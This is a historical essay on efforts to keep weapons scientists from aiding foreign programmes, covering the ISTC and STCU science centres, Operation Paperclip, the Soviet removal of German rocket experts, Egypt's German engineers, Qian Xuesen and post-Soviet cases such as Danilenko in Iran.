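Both science centres published more about their results than the other American-backed programmes for weapons scientists. By 2010 the ISTC had given more than $850 million in grants, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. The centre's current director, Angelieva (2025), in *Kazakhstan*, put total funding at about $1.5 billion.

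| Date | Projects | Money | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 236 | about $140 million contributed by mid-1996 | over 12,000 | National Research Council |
| July 1998 | 593 | nearly $175 million in projects | 21,000 | Alessi and Lehman |
| 2010–2011 | over 2,700 | over $850 million in grants | about 76,000 | WMD Junction |
| October 2025 | over 4,700 | about $1.5 billion in total | 85,000 | Angelieva |

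The recent figures are rough. In August 2025, the Kazakh government's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025) gave a total of 76,000 scientists, a number already circulating in 2011. Two months later, Angelieva put the total at 85,000.

Even an exact count of participants would not show how many of the experts of greatest concern took part. By 2011 the centre had supported 76,000 people, more than its earlier estimate of 50,000 to 70,000 Russian specialists, but that total included people from other former Soviet republics and colleagues who had never worked on weapons. Except for some cooperation on biological weapons, the American programmes never drew up a joint list of the experts or institutes of greatest concern, so they could not work out what share of those people had received a grant.

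The totals also make the support each person received look larger than it was. Dividing $850 million by 76,000 gives about $11,000 per person over some 17 years, including equipment and overhead. At the 1998 rate of spending, that would keep someone on a project for a little over three years. Some people no doubt had grants for much longer and others for only a few months.

The Arms Control Association distinguishes between engaging scientists in short-term research and giving them permanent work outside the weapons complex. The centres carefully counted the scientists they engaged, but they did not keep accurate records of how many jobs they created or check how many of those jobs still existed years later. Like the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), a US Department of Energy programme that sought commercial work for weapons scientists, they could report tens of thousands of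 participants but at most a few thousand new jobs. Counting participants also tempted the centres to fund younger specialists, who were easy to work with and expected to keep their weapons jobs, over older ones who had lost their income and had few prospects.

These records cannot show how many transfers of expertise the grants prevented. They look the same for a scientist who stayed in Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) because of a grant and one who would have stayed anyway. Alessi and Lehman call the centre a safety valve that helped to prevent a haemorrhage of weapons scientists, and they point out that it had supported more people than worked at Los Alamos and Livermore combined. That comparison is good evidence of the centre's reach, but not of how many scientists would have gone abroad without it.

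It would be wrong to credit the centre with everyone who stayed. Staff at the design laboratories went unpaid for months in 1993, almost a year before the centre opened, yet in 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment still knew of no nuclear specialist confirmed to have gone to a state such as Iraq. Most of these people had therefore stayed through some of the worst months without an ISTC salary. The hope of a grant may have helped keep them, and some departures may have gone unnoticed. The National Research Council judged the centre favourably but wrote that it could not by itself prevent determined espionage.

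### Companies, conferences and the centre in Kyiv

Research grants were a sensible way to begin, because the scientists needed money quickly and the business contacts and training that lead to permanent jobs take years to build. But the centre's founders did not intend to pay for research indefinitely. In June 1997 the board began approving outside "partners", which could pay for research through the ISTC and use its tax exemption, its right to inspect the work and its standard contracts. A foreign company trying to hire Russian scientists directly faced heavy taxes, institutes that might not pass on the pay, and sometimes demands from organised crime. Within about a year the board had approved more than two dozen partners, including 3M, Dow Chemical and Hitachi Chemical.

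The list also included the US Department of Energy and Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories. Public bodies like these came to dominate the scheme. More than 90 percent of the money for partner projects at the Moscow centre came from US government agencies, according to the Arms Control Association. Most of these agencies wanted a piece of research done and had no interest in creating permanent jobs. The scheme brought in more money, but most of it still came from the US government, whose funding burden the scheme was supposed to reduce.

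The centre also ran workshops and technical seminars, where scientists could develop new proposals and meet possible collaborators. Project budgets included travel, and the centre paid for scientists to attend conferences. Many of them had spent their careers in secret laboratories, so they had few foreign contacts and little experience of how scientists elsewhere competed for funding. Travel also carried a risk, because a hostile government can approach a scientist more easily at a conference abroad than in a closed city. The programme accepted that risk in order to bring the scientists into ordinary civilian science.

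Ukraine did not want to join a centre based in Moscow, so it got its own. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States founded the STCU in Kyiv in 1993 on much the same model. Because Chernobyl had exploded in Ukraine seven years earlier, the founding agreement added an aim that the Moscow centre did not have, dealing with the consequences of nuclear reactor accidents. The STCU was much smaller. By January 2026 it had spent over $470 million on nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*, or about $200,000 a project, compared with roughly $315,000 at the ISTC up to 2010. The two centres had the same purpose and some of the same donors, but they communicated little and at times followed different policies on creating jobs.

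### Russia's withdrawal

American support for the ISTC weakened first, falling from $25 million at the start to $24 million in the 1995 fiscal year and $15 million in 1996. By then the State Department had taken over responsibility for the money from the Defense Department, and a programme of this size had to compete there for funds with embassies and the training of diplomats. By 1998 the European Union was giving substantially more than the United States.

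By 2011 Russia had recovered enough to hold almost $500 billion in foreign reserves, and foreign aid had become an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). Sergei Kislyak, Russia's ambassador to Washington, who had negotiated the centre's creation, now said its mission was accomplished. He had a point, since most of the Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and the government was spending more on science.

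Suspicion of foreign access also played a part. Russian security agencies complained that the centre exposed the country to military and commercial espionage, much as members of parliament had in 1993. The American programmes had made this suspicion worse by failing to coordinate their visits, so project managers from the ISTC and two Energy Department programmes would each ask to see the same sites and people. Russia had put up with the visitors when it needed the money, but it no longer needed the money enough to do so.

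WMD Junction adds a political explanation. The Russian ministry that coordinated work with the centre had become Rosatom, a state corporation that sold reactors abroad and competed with companies from the donor countries, so it had little reason to keep running an aid programme. The Academy of Sciences could have taken over, but it did not seem very interested and lacked access to the sensitive sites. The scientists themselves strongly supported the centre, but they had lost their Soviet-era influence in Moscow to the security services.

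President Medvedev announced on 11 August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the centre. The future of some 340 projects was uncertain until June 2011, when Russia agreed to let every approved project finish before it gave the required six months' notice. Russia expected to leave by 2015. Most of the centre's work was in Russia, where its projects were worth about $155 million in April 2011, compared with about $95 million elsewhere.

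Americans disagreed about whether an intact Russian weapons complex was a serious danger. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official responsible for nonproliferation, thought the centre's support for the institutes that made the weapons had probably undone any good it had done by diverting people from weapons work. Kevin Ryan, a retired general at Harvard, replied that Russia's military institutes threatened the United States far less than the programmes of Iran and North Korea did. Neither disputed that the centre's money had helped the institutes.

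### The centres in 2026

The ISTC closed its Moscow headquarters and moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. The remaining members drew up a new treaty, the ISTC's *Agreement Continuing the International Science and Technology Center*. It still required the host government's consent, provided for inspections and kept grants tax-free. It also widened the centre's work to include people whose knowledge has both civilian and military uses, and allowed projects outside the member states if the board agreed unanimously. The European Union's *Annex to the Joint Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016) lists the parties as the EU, the United States, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Kazakhstan, Armenia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The list omits Russia, Belarus (an earlier member) and Canada (which was still paying in 2011).

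The STCU lost its American support more abruptly. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations as soon as possible, including the STCU (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The order says that remaining in the listed bodies is contrary to American interests, but gives no reason specific to the STCU. The ISTC is not on the list.

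The STCU's board had met as recently as September 2025, with American representatives present, and approved $16.2 million in funding for that year. Some of its work was still close to its original purpose, such as EU-funded training in Azerbaijan for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies. It was also helping Ukrainian scientists displaced by Russia's invasion. They may need support as badly as the scientists of 1992 did, but the EU is now the only major donor left. Russia first claimed in 2022 that the centre had funded biological weapons research for the Pentagon. Western governments and the STCU rejected the claim.

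The ISTC still runs, with a broader and more ordinary scientific programme. Its board, still chaired by Ronald Lehman, met in Armenia in October 2026, and the next month the centre helped to run a conference in Kyrgyzstan on diseases that pass from animals to people. The EU pays for its work on medical emergencies in Southeast Asia. Japan is paying for three projects approved in December 2025, on how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination, making hydrogen with sunlight, and making hydrogen from farm waste. A weapons designer who was 35 when the Soviet Union broke up would now be about 70, so few of the people the centre was created for can still be looking for a job.

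## Case histories: scientists recruited, held or expelled after 1945

In 1945 the victors took Germany's weapons specialists away, whereas the science centres later paid weapons scientists to stay at home. The victors wanted the Germans' knowledge for their own weapons, but they also practised *denial*, which means recruiting or holding a scientist mainly so that a rival cannot have them.

### Operation Paperclip

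The United States began recruiting German scientists, engineers and technicians in July 1945, at first in secret and with the stated aim of shortening the war against Japan. The programme later took the name Paperclip, after the paperclips on the candidates' files. Its most famous recruits were Wernher von Braun and the team behind the V-2, the first ballistic missile, who had chosen to surrender to the Americans.

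The number of specialists recruited under Paperclip is uncertain. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, which draws lessons about AI talent from Paperclip, gives the usual total of more than 1,600. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, reports 642 arrivals under Paperclip and related programmes up to the end of 1952, and cites a historian's estimate of about 900 people from Germany and Austria in all. The American archives hold about 1,700 files on foreign scientists, but some of those people never left Europe.

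Hans Ziegler, an engineer who had worked on fuses for German bombs and shells, signed a contract with the US Army Signal Corps in March 1947. He arrived without a valid visa and lived in military custody, while an officer reported on his behaviour and investigators checked his letters. In May 1949 another officer escorted him to Niagara Falls and into Canada so that he could re-enter the United States legally. He became a US citizen in 1954 and ended his career in charge of 400 people. Pay was a major attraction, since the Signal Corps offered far more than a scientist could earn in West Germany. Of the first 16 Germans at Ziegler's laboratory, 11 were still there about twenty years later.

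Others turned the Americans down, saying they wanted to rebuild German research, and a few who accepted went home after several years. But the United States gained a great deal from those who stayed. Von Braun supervised the building of the Saturn V moon rocket. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, left the army's laboratory for a private company that paid much better, and there he invented a way to isolate components on a chip that became important for integrated circuits. The recruits also filled posts that American physicists had left for universities and industry when the war ended.

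### Keeping specialists out of Soviet reach

As relations with Moscow worsened, keeping scientists from the Soviets became the stronger motive. A top-secret American list from 1949 named Austrians whose return Washington wanted to prevent "at all costs", because Vienna lay in the middle of the Soviet zone. The list included Erwin Schrödinger, Wolfgang Pauli and Lise Meitner. All three were famous for basic physics, which a rival could read about in published papers.

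Denial could also mean bringing in people the government had no use for. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, reached New York in June 1953. Most government laboratories either did not want her or expected trouble getting her a security clearance. She waited in a hotel while the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), which ran Paperclip, wrote to more than 20 companies. Monsanto hired her in January 1954.

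In the CIA's *German Scientists* (1950), an official called the early American programme to deny German specialists to rivals "almost a complete failure". It had offered jobs in America, reopened laboratories in Germany and handed out extra rations, but Washington never settled on a firm policy, and immigration rules got in the way. In July 1946 General McNarney recommended abandoning the general plan and moving the important specialists, with their families, to the United States or Britain. Soon afterwards Josef Schintlmeister, a physicist working for the Soviet Union, came to the American zone to recruit colleagues. The Americans could not make him a firm offer and considered kidnapping him or compromising him in Soviet eyes, but he went back to Russia. The official concluded that closing the borders would fail unless scientists had real professional and economic reasons to stay.

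That conclusion is plausible, but the failure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The memo lists a dozen specialists whom the Soviet Union had taken, many of them before the Americans could make any offer. One was Manfred von Ardenne, a physicist and inventor. Mick's *Serving Two Dictators* describes a letter in which von Ardenne had offered his services to the Americans, but the Red Army reached Berlin first.

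By 1950 American officials were also worried about Germans working in neutral countries. The US Air Force's *German Scientists* (1950) describes how the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt had permission to travel to India, where the government had hired him to help design a fighter, even though he was on the denial list. But the JIOA warned that refusing a specialist even a short trip might make him more open to Russian offers, and anyone determined to leave could walk into the French or Soviet zone. The agency thought that only moving specialists to friendly territory would make denial certain, and that otherwise the best policy was to keep them content.

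Removing scientists from Germany became harder as the country recovered. In the summer of 1951, JIOA recruiters pressed German scientists so hard to move to America that the West German government and the British were about to protest. American officials in Germany had the recruiters sent back to Washington. British intelligence called the effort "a clumsy approach" that would give the communists propaganda, according to the CIA's *Conversation with Mr. Park Armstrong, Department of State* (1951). In the CIA's *Reply to Memoranda HITE* (1951), the head of intelligence at the US High Commission complains that Washington did not understand how the programme affected Germany in 1951, because the country had changed since 1946.

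### What the recruiters overlooked

American policy excluded "ardent Nazis". According to a staff memo published by the National Security Archive, many recruits had belonged to Nazi organisations but said they had been inactive or had joined as a formality. President Truman had also forbidden recruiting Nazis, and *What Was Operation Paperclip?* describes how officials got round the ban by cleaning up the records. Ziegler left for America before a German denazification court had ruled on his case, so the court dropped it.

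The worst crime the Allies overlooked was the use of forced labour. Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built V-2s in tunnels near Nordhausen, where thousands died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. The leading rocket engineers visited the tunnels regularly. Walter Dornberger, who ran the rocket programme for the army, and Arthur Rudolph, a senior engineer, had specifically asked for prisoners. Both later worked in the United States. Von Braun's team denied any responsibility after the war, and none of the Allies, including the Soviet Union, intended to punish the experts they wanted to recruit.

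The Americans wanted to keep scientists from working for the Soviet Union, which made it harder to be strict about whom they recruited. A candidate they rejected for his past might go there instead, so even a man of modest talent and a bad record could seem worth taking.

### The Soviet transfer of October 1946

The Soviet Union also started with offers. In 1945 Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer studying the V-2 in Germany, sent people into the American zone to try to recruit the rocket's designers with high pay, food and the right to stay in Germany. Few accepted, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight controls, did. He wanted to stay in Germany, and his wife wanted to even more. He received $1,250 a month, a spacious house and charge of hundreds of Germans, who drew up a full set of plans for the V-2 and got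 it back into production.

The Germans stayed at home for little more than a year. In May 1946 Stalin signed a secret order to move all the missile work, and the Germans doing it, to the Soviet Union. On the night of 21 to 22 October, soldiers and security officers woke some 2,300 experts in several fields and put them and their families on trains. The secret police had given no warning, so that nobody could run away. In all, about 3,000 specialists went east between 1945 and 1947. Only a minority had a university degree, because the Soviet Union wanted technicians too. The Western Allies had at first taken only a few hundred people and relied more on captured documents.

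The Soviet Union did not want the Germans to learn much in return. An order of August 1946 had already set up a branch of the main rocket institute on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, to employ the Germans while isolating them from the institute's other work, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The nuclear programme had a similar system. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) describes two research groups working on the same general problems, one that included Germans and one with only Soviet staff. The Soviet group saw the Germans' results, but the Germans seldom if ever saw the Soviet group's. Guards accompanied any German who left the compound.

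This made it easy for the Soviets to extract the Germans' knowledge without depending on them. Gröttrup's team designed the R-10, an improved V-2 with a longer range, and Soviet reviewers liked it. In December 1948 he told them there was no point in continuing unless his team could run experiments. The Soviets never let him build the R-10. Meanwhile Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme and saw the Germans as competitors, was developing a similar rocket in Moscow.

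The Germans soon had little reason to try. At first, many believed they would go home once they finished their projects, but they received bonuses and new projects instead. After 1949, many leading specialists took on no new responsibilities, and most of the others did what their managers required but offered no ideas. Gröttrup gave up the leadership at the end of 1950. Several colleagues who were willing to carry on moved to a laboratory in Moscow and got home years later than those who were unwilling. The authorities also punished the loudest critics by keeping them up to two years longer, so the safest way to get home was to contribute little and avoid complaining. Mick observes that even a dictatorship cannot force people to be creative, since nobody can tell whether a scientist has run out of ideas or is withholding them.

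The Soviet ministries also wanted the Germans gone, because they were expensive and their knowledge was going out of date. But the leading specialists had learned something about recent Soviet work, so they had to wait until that knowledge was out of date too. Mick puts this extra wait at one to five years. In the autumn of 1952 the authorities took the nuclear specialists at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, off all classified work and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group left for Germany in March 1955, after what the CIA called a "cooling off period" of about two and a half years.

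From 1951, Western intelligence had an office in Frankfurt specifically to question the returning scientists. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) recounts that human sources, including these scientists, supplied the names of Soviet engineers and the locations of several sites, but nothing on the types or performance of missiles the Germans had not worked on. Isolating the Germans from other projects probably protected Soviet secrets better than delaying their return did, because they could not reveal work they had never seen.

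### How much the Germans advanced Soviet rocketry

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had intercontinental missiles. When Western intelligence confirmed this, a NATO official reportedly exclaimed, "We captured the wrong Germans." Historians still disagree about how much the Germans contributed. David's account gives them little credit, because no missile they worked on ever became operational and the Soviet Union had a separate programme they could not enter. Chertok likewise wrote that the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, bore no German "birth marks". By contrast, the US Department of Defense's formerly secret *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* credits the Germans with letting the Soviets "leap years ahead". Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, points out that the conical shape of the R-7 resembles one Gröttrup's team had proposed.

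Some of these witnesses had a reputation to protect. Chertok, for example, spent his career in the Soviet programme and had reason to stress its independence. The American history does not calculate how many years the Germans saved the Soviets, and it concedes that, so far as the Germans knew, the Soviet Union produced none of their designs while they were there.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the Germans' designs from the training they gave. The Soviet engineers had almost no practical experience of large missiles when the Germans arrived. Together, the two groups documented the V-2, assembled it from German and Soviet parts, and launched it at a new test range in October 1947. The Germans remarked on how fast their Soviet colleagues progressed after that. The Germans probably saved the Soviet Union a good deal of time in the first two or three years and much less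 afterwards, when they were designing rockets on an island with no means of testing them. Guidance may be an exception, since the Soviet Union kept the guidance specialists longest.

A group under Nikolaus Riehl, who had directed research at a German uranium company, developed the process for making pure uranium metal at a plant east of Moscow. By mid-1946 the plant was producing a ton a month, and the CIA thought the Germans had probably brought this forward by six to twelve months. The Germans also worked on separating uranium isotopes, but apparently made no direct contribution to the design of the bomb. Much of the nuclear programme depended on uranium metal, so getting it sooner could shorten the whole schedule, though perhaps by less than six to twelve months.

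The CIA believed that the Germans could have kept making substantial contributions if the Soviet authorities had brought them into the military programme instead of isolating them. The authorities apparently judged the security risk too great and sent them home.

### Egypt's German engineers

By 1960 German specialists were working for President Nasser of Egypt, who wanted rockets and jet aircraft to use against Israel. They could leave when their contracts ended. About 500 Germans were there by the mid-1960s, though only around ten were scientists on the rocket programme and many of the rest built aircraft. Messerschmitt, whom the Americans had tried to keep track of in 1950, directed work on the jets. *Agents, Scientists, and "Death Rays"* (2016) describes how Austrians also had a large part in the aircraft work. One was Ferdinand Brandner, an engine designer and former ardent Nazi whom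 the Soviets had deported to the Soviet Union in 1946. He had worked so hard there that resentful colleagues later kept him out of a senior job in West Germany.

Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, answered with a campaign of threats and attacks called Operation Damocles. Bombs targeted Wolfgang Pilz, the leading rocket scientist, and others. In the German town of Lörrach, someone fired a pistol at a professor who was researching electronics for Egypt. In March 1963 the Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents for threatening the daughter of Paul Goercke, another of the experts. The scandal endangered Israel's relations with West Germany, so Prime Minister Ben-Gurion stopped the operation, and Mossad's director, Isser Harel, resigned. His successor, Meir Amit, said that Harel had overestimated the danger from the missiles.

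West Germany then tried to bring the scientists home. According to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, cited in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, the government offered them jobs and nearly all accepted, "perhaps in fear for their lives". If he is right, the threats made the job offers more attractive.

News reports from the time describe a slower and less orderly end to the Germans' work in Egypt. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* reported that two of the roughly ten rocket scientists had left, and that 120 workers at an aircraft factory had given notice for the end of 1964. The agency's later *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reported that more than 120 new Germans had arrived since early December, more than replacing those who had gone. According to *Five German Rocket Experts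 Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*, Germans still in Cairo denied that anyone had lured their colleagues away and boasted that two Germans were applying for every vacancy. They had an interest in saying so, and most of these reports relied on unnamed sources in Cairo.

In 1965 Egypt found it harder to replace the Germans who left. At least 80 went home in five months. *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* gives three reasons: the German government and German companies were offering them money, Egypt was running out of the foreign currency it used to pay them, and morale had fallen after Cairo and Bonn quarrelled over West Germany's decision to establish relations with Israel. Pilz refused to renew his contract and left secretly. His lawyer confirmed in *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* that by then no German held a senior post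 in the missile programme.

The timing suggests that job offers did more than the attacks to get the scientists to leave. Some 500 Germans were still working in Egypt well after Mossad had called off its campaign, and most of the leading rocket scientists left only once there was work for them at home. The attacks may have delayed Pilz's departure. *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites* reports a broadcast interview in which he said he would not return to West Germany because the authorities there could not guarantee his safety. But Egypt's shortage of currency would have pushed people out even if Bonn had offered nothing, and nobody can say how many scientists had the attacks in mind when they considered the job offers.

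The offers also needed to reach only a few senior people. Egypt could easily replace an aircraft worker, but it was still looking for replacements for Pilz and his senior colleagues after they left. Egypt test-fired rockets in 1962 but never developed a reliable guidance system, so losing the few people who might have solved that problem hurt the program more than losing a hundred fitters would have.

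The West German government was slow to act. The opposition attacked Chancellor Erhard for ignoring Israel's fears. Heinrich Gronau, who had directed jet production in Egypt, claimed the government had known of the work and encouraged it. According to *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program*, he said it had even urged technicians who wanted to come home to remain in Egypt.

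### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, who was born in China, had become one of America's leading rocket scientists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and in 1945 he went to Germany to question von Braun for the American military. He had no wish to leave the United States until 1950, when the government accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. He then decided to return to China and packed his belongings for shipment.

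Officials seized the shipment and accused him of taking secret documents, a charge they could not sustain, according to *The American Promise*. They arrested him and held him for about two weeks. Immigration officials wanted to deport him, but defence officials wanted to keep him in the United States because he knew too much to be allowed into communist China. For five years he lived under surveillance and could not leave the Los Angeles area. In 1955 the United States let him go in exchange for 11 American prisoners from the Korean War, according to the Linda Hall Library.

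The delay did keep Qian from working for China for five years, and it kept him away from new American secrets. In a 1998 briefing, the Defense Intelligence Agency said he had taken Titan missile technology to China. Aftergood (2008) points out in *Tsien Hsue-Shen and the Secret* that this is impossible, because the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, a month after Qian had left.

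But China had no missile industry, so it needed someone who understood the whole subject, could train others and could organise a large research programme more than it needed the latest secrets. Five years without classified work did little to reduce Qian's knowledge of this kind. He kept teaching at Caltech and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, an important book on controlling complex systems such as guided missiles, according to SpaceTech Asia. The Soviet specialists in charge of the German returnees had faced an easier task, because they only had to wait until particular facts about Soviet projects were out of date.

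Back in China, Qian led the development of the Dongfeng missiles. The Nuclear Museum quotes Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, as saying that deporting Qian "was the stupidest thing this country ever did". Kimball assumed that Qian would otherwise have stayed, which is quite likely, since he had built his career in America and Caltech begged him not to go. It is harder to say how much Qian sped up China's missile program, because the Soviet Union gave China rockets and technical help in the late 1950s and other Chinese engineers had also trained abroad. Without him, China's missiles could plausibly have come a few years later, but no source measures the delay.

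The government's suspicion of Qian undermined its effort to keep his skills from China. Taking away his clearance gave him a reason to leave, and holding him for five years made him resent the United States. When he left, he said he did not plan to come back. The government had alienated him and then handed him to China, which was the worst outcome if it really thought him dangerous.

### Who is missing from these histories

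All four stories are well known because something dramatic happened: a moon landing, a mass deportation, a bombing campaign, a Chinese missile. Historians would have little to write about a scientist who turned down a foreign offer and went back to teaching, or an engineer who emigrated and achieved nothing. These cases can therefore show how a job offer, a border guard or a grievance affects someone's choice, but not how often scientists refuse to go or fail after they arrive.

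Historians could learn more about refusals from the 1,700 American files, which include people who never crossed the Atlantic. A careful count might show how many of them had rejected an offer, but Hagmann notes that no one has yet studied the files systematically. Even a complete count would describe people choosing under unusual pressure. Many Germans in 1945 had no job and too little to eat, and Mick writes that calories were then more tempting than money. Heinz Barwich, a physicist with three small children and a fourth on the way, said his decision to go to the Soviet Union had not been difficult.

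## Case histories: what spread after 1991, and what other states did with their scientists

Few reports of transfers from former Soviet institutes give a name, a date and a confirmed destination. For each, it helps to ask separately whether the scientist dealt with a foreign programme and whether this helped the programme build weapons. In the table below, *proven* means independent evidence or both sides confirm the claim. *Probable* means the evidence is good but not conclusive. *Disputed* means the evidence conflicts or comes mainly from people with a stake in the answer.

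| Case | Dealings with a foreign programme | Help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Missile engineers recruited for North Korea, 1992 | Proven | Probable, but the amount is disputed |
| Vyacheslav Danilenko, explosives specialist, in Iran from 1996 | Proven | Probable |
| Biologists whom Iran approached in the 1990s | Approaches proven, hiring probable | Disputed |
| Igor Domaradskij's offer to the Chinese embassy, 1992 | Offer probable, on his own account | None known |
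| Chemical weapons specialists and Syria, 1990s | Probable | Disputed |
| Iranian students in St Petersburg, until 1998 | Proven | Unknown |

### Missile engineers for North Korea

In February 1992 a recruiter named Anatoliy Rubtsov began looking for missile specialists in Miass, a town in the Urals. The Makeyev Design Bureau there was responsible for submarine-launched missiles and the shorter-range Scud. Rubtsov posed as a Russian official but worked for North Korea, and offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* reconstructs what happened next from press reports. In August ten of his recruits visited North Korea to check that the offer was real. On 15 October police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport, and on 5 November they stopped a second group, which brought the total to 64. The story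 reached the press in December, which is probably why some accounts date the arrests to that month. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months, then sent them home.

Russia also put pressure on North Korea. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Georgy Kunadze, threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile or nuclear scientists.

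Some of the engineers may have gone to North Korea anyway. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that several had reached the country and offered blueprints and advice. The Musudan missile, which North Korea tested successfully in 2016, appears to use the engine and many design features of the R-27, an old Makeyev submarine missile. This is good evidence that designs or hardware reached North Korea, but weaker evidence that engineers did, since North Korea could have bought engines or drawings without hiring anyone.

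Experts disagree about how much Russian help North Korea's missile programme had. Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes the missile analyst Robert Schmucker's theory that Russians ran the programme while the North Koreans did little more than put the pieces together. His main evidence was that North Korea had performed few important missile tasks on its own. American government analysts were sceptical, and a senior CIA official warned against underrating what the North Koreans could do themselves.

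In a murkier account, police reportedly stopped 36 nuclear physicists at Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east, on their way to North Korea, though the airport apparently had no scheduled flights to that country.

North Korea was still seeking rocket technology in 2011, when Ukraine's security service caught two North Korean spies trying to steal it from engineers in Dnipro (Peterson 2017, *Ukraine Says Its Rocket Engines Not Behind North Korea’s Missile Success*).

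### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

Danilenko, born in 1934, spent three decades at the Chelyabinsk-70 warhead laboratory, working on the physics of explosions and on making tiny diamonds by blasting graphite. Around 1990 he left and set up a company in Kyiv to produce the diamonds. By the mid-1990s he was in financial difficulty, and in 1995 he offered his diamond expertise to the Iranian embassy. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, whose Physics Research Center ran Iran's secret nuclear work, gave him a contract. *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) takes this history largely from documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

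He told the IAEA that he had gone to Iran, and Iran confirmed that he was there from 1996 to 2001, but what he taught is disputed. According to information that governments gave the agency, Iran was developing a way to set off a shell of explosive evenly over its surface, which would help it make a warhead small enough for a missile, and tested the system in 2003. Iran denies this. The IAEA (2011) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert, whom it did not name, had helped with the system and with the equipment that measured the test.

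The evidence consists mostly of similarities to Danilenko's published work. The measuring technique closely resembled one that he and his colleagues had published in the early 1990s. A steel chamber for containing explosions, which Iran reportedly installed at the Parchin military site in 2000, matched one in his publications. Diplomats also told the Associated Press that, according to Danilenko's son-in-law, Danilenko had supervised the chamber's construction.

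Danilenko told RFE/RL that the agency's description of him was "black PR". He said he had only lectured on making diamonds with explosives, understood nothing of nuclear physics, and would not have been allowed to leave Iran so freely if he had known its secrets. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, argued that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds his whole career. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, replied that Danilenko's account of the early diamond work covers only a few years of the 1960s, and that he has never said what else he did at Chelyabinsk-70. His group there studied how explosions compress materials, which is central to designing a bomb.

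Gorwitz's reply makes it hard to believe that Danilenko knew nothing about weapons, but it doesn't show what he told the Iranians. They could also have learned from other sources, such as a 1969 US Navy patent that described the basic idea of the explosive system. By 2015 the agency was more cautious, writing only that Iran "could have benefitted" from the expert (IAEA 2015). Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and the documents confirm the explosives project in detail. Albright and Heinonen (2019), in *Shock Wave Generator for Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, call foreign help "key" to the project, but their account of Danilenko's part still relies mainly on the IAEA's findings and the project's similarity to his papers. Danilenko told the agency that he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes.

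The case is awkward for supporters of redirection because Danilenko had already left the weapons laboratory, found a civilian product and started a company. He approached Iran when the company got into trouble. The civilian work also made a convenient cover. Albright and colleagues write that every scientist they know of who gave important help to a secret nuclear programme had first offered something more innocent.

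### Biologists, chemists and students

Iran's approaches to Russian biologists are well documented because several people who turned them down later talked to reporters. According to Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology, many of the first contacts came from Mehdi Rezayat, a pharmacologist who called himself a scientific adviser to Iran's president. The visiting delegations usually asked about scientific exchanges or business, but two scientists said the Iranians had asked them outright to help make biological weapons. The visitors were especially interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops.

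Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of a Moscow institute, said the institute had refused an Iranian offer in 1997. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002) adds that Lipkin could not vouch for every employee, since the institute lost 15 percent of its researchers that year.

There is less evidence about those who accepted offers. The figure of at least five scientists comes from what their colleagues told a newspaper. An Iranian opposition group claimed that several Russians had signed up, some on one-year contracts, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. A Moscow newspaper reported that in 1998 Anatoliy Makarov, while still director of a Russian institute for plant diseases, led a delegation to Tehran and passed on information about using crop diseases as weapons.

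Igor Domaradskij, by contrast, wanted to sell his skills but could not find a buyer. He approached the Chinese embassy in 1992, and it ignored him. In May 1993 he approached the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, and again reportedly got no answer. Shalkovskyi writes that Domaradskij also approached the North Korean embassy, and that the Russian authorities learned of his offers only in 1996. By then Domaradskij had described them in a published memoir.

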